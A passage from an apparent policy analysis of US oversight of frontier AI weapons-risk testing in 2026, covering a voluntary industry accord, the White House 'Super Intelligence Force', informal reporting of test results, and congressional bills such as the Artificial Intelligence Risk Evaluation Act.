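Trump accurately called this "self-policing", since the companies hire the auditors and the accord is voluntary. After meeting officials in the autumn, the companies promised to have their internal teams and auditors in place by the end of 2026, according to the Czech news report *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (iDNES.cz, 2026). There is little to assess until the independent committee that will judge whether they are keeping to the accord meets. The White House said the companies wanted that to happen by January 31, 2027.

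The Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials that Trump announced on October 4, is responsible for the government's side of this. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it. *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026), an article on the conservative news site RedState, quotes him as saying after the first meeting that the group had set out a "protocol and path" for implementing the accord. The Associated Press wrote three weeks later that the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies.

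The Force is a policy group and does not appear to test models itself. It has 120 days to report to Trump, so the report is due in early or mid-February 2027, depending on when the count began. At its first meeting, it asked the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology to study three subjects, including biosecurity and technology with both peaceful and harmful uses. That study is the closest successor to Homeland Security's 2024 assignment. Its usefulness will depend heavily on whether the council sees CAISSI's and NNSA's test results, because CWMD seems to have worked without any.

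Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists the Defense, Justice and Homeland Security departments and the Federal Trade Commission among the agencies the Force will work with. That list is partial and does not include the Department of Energy. If Energy is not involved, the Force would be considering catastrophic misuse without the department that knows most about nuclear weapons, though Energy could easily be asked to help later.

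### Who hears about a bad result, and who can act

The developer is the first to learn the test results, because the agreements are meant to get it to improve its product voluntarily. It is also the only party that can reliably act on the results, and under the accord it now has an internal team that is supposed to notice problems.

Reporting within the government is less formal than it was on paper in 2024, when NSM-25 required Commerce and Energy to send the President yearly reports on their tests. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that a White House office had recently asked the center's staff to report to it informally.

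Critics fear that political appointees will soften or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think that being close to the President could bring the center more influence and money. Both are possible, and the White House should hear quickly about a bad result involving a biological weapon. But the arrangement is informal, and conversations leave much less of a record of what officials knew and recommended than a required written report would. An inspector or a congressional committee can ask for such a report later.

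No one in this chain has a clear power to keep a dangerous model off the market. The Justice Department can use long-standing criminal laws to prosecute people who try to make chemical or biological weapons, and in November it announced a task force to coordinate its AI cases. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes the task force's targets as foreign states, international criminal groups, and people or companies engaged in fraud or other unlawful conduct. Prosecutors can use these powers against someone who misuses a model, but the powers are of little help against a company that has released a risky model without breaking any law.

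The Force may propose something stronger. Under its reported charter, it is to consider whether AI companies should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches, hacking and attempts to get round their safeguards, which could include a customer repeatedly trying to obtain a recipe for a toxin. Companies would still only have to report incidents, not submit models for testing.

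### Bills in Congress

Only Congress can require testing in a way that the next President could not undo alone. The most direct proposal is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley (Republican) and Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) introduced in September 2025. It would give the Department of Energy 90 days to set up a programme of tests, some of them classified, for advanced AI systems.

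The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same general threshold as in Biden's order. Their developers would have to take part in the programme and, if asked, hand over material such as code, training data and model weights. A company that released a model without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, and the Department of Energy would have to propose a permanent system of oversight in the meantime.

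The bill would give the Department of Energy a right to see the models, which section 4.1(b) did not. The department would no longer depend on a company's goodwill or on Commerce's negotiators, and a company could not offer only the version trained to refuse. The case for the bill has grown stronger since 2025, because voluntary access has to continue through changes of director, name and policy. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a technology and civil rights group, asked the Associated Press what role government testing plays if companies are also encouraged to set up or hire their own evaluators, and a statute would settle that question.

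There are good objections too:

- **Theft.** The weights of the leading models would be an extraordinary prize for a foreign spy, and the bill could bring many of them together in one department. Energy is used to guarding secrets, but a company that keeps its weights in one place has fewer places to defend.
- **Capacity.** Few people can grade answers about weapons, and the bill would also have Energy look into loss of control and harm to civil liberties and jobs. Testers could easily end up with less time for the weapons questions that only they can answer.
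- **The threshold.** Biological design tools often use far less computing than chatbots. Biden's order had a lower threshold for them, and this bill does not.
- **Delay.** The White House argued in the June order that burdensome regulation would stifle innovation. A queue for testing could hold up useful models, especially if Congress provided too little money for testers.

The objection about capacity is the most serious, but funding and a narrower list of subjects could address much of it. The bill also seems too lenient in one respect. Its ban applies to companies that refuse to take part, so a company that cooperated fully and got an alarming result could apparently still release the model.

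The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee and does not appear to have come to a vote.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. It appeared in the same week as OpenAI's blueprint for federal rules, according to Khan (2026) in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) writes that what seems to be the same draft would create a federal framework and temporarily override some state AI laws.

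The override could affect what the public learns about weapons risk, because California's 2025 law on frontier models requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, including help with CBRN weapons. If Congress suspended such laws, the public would need disclosure at least as good under the federal framework, and the center's recent silence is discouraging.

Trahan has also criticised the Super Intelligence Force for lacking a durable strategy backed by Congress. Her own proposal was still a draft in June. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the center more money and support, which suggests that at least one large developer would accept a stronger government tester. The present Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then, including Hawley and Blumenthal's, will have to be reintroduced.
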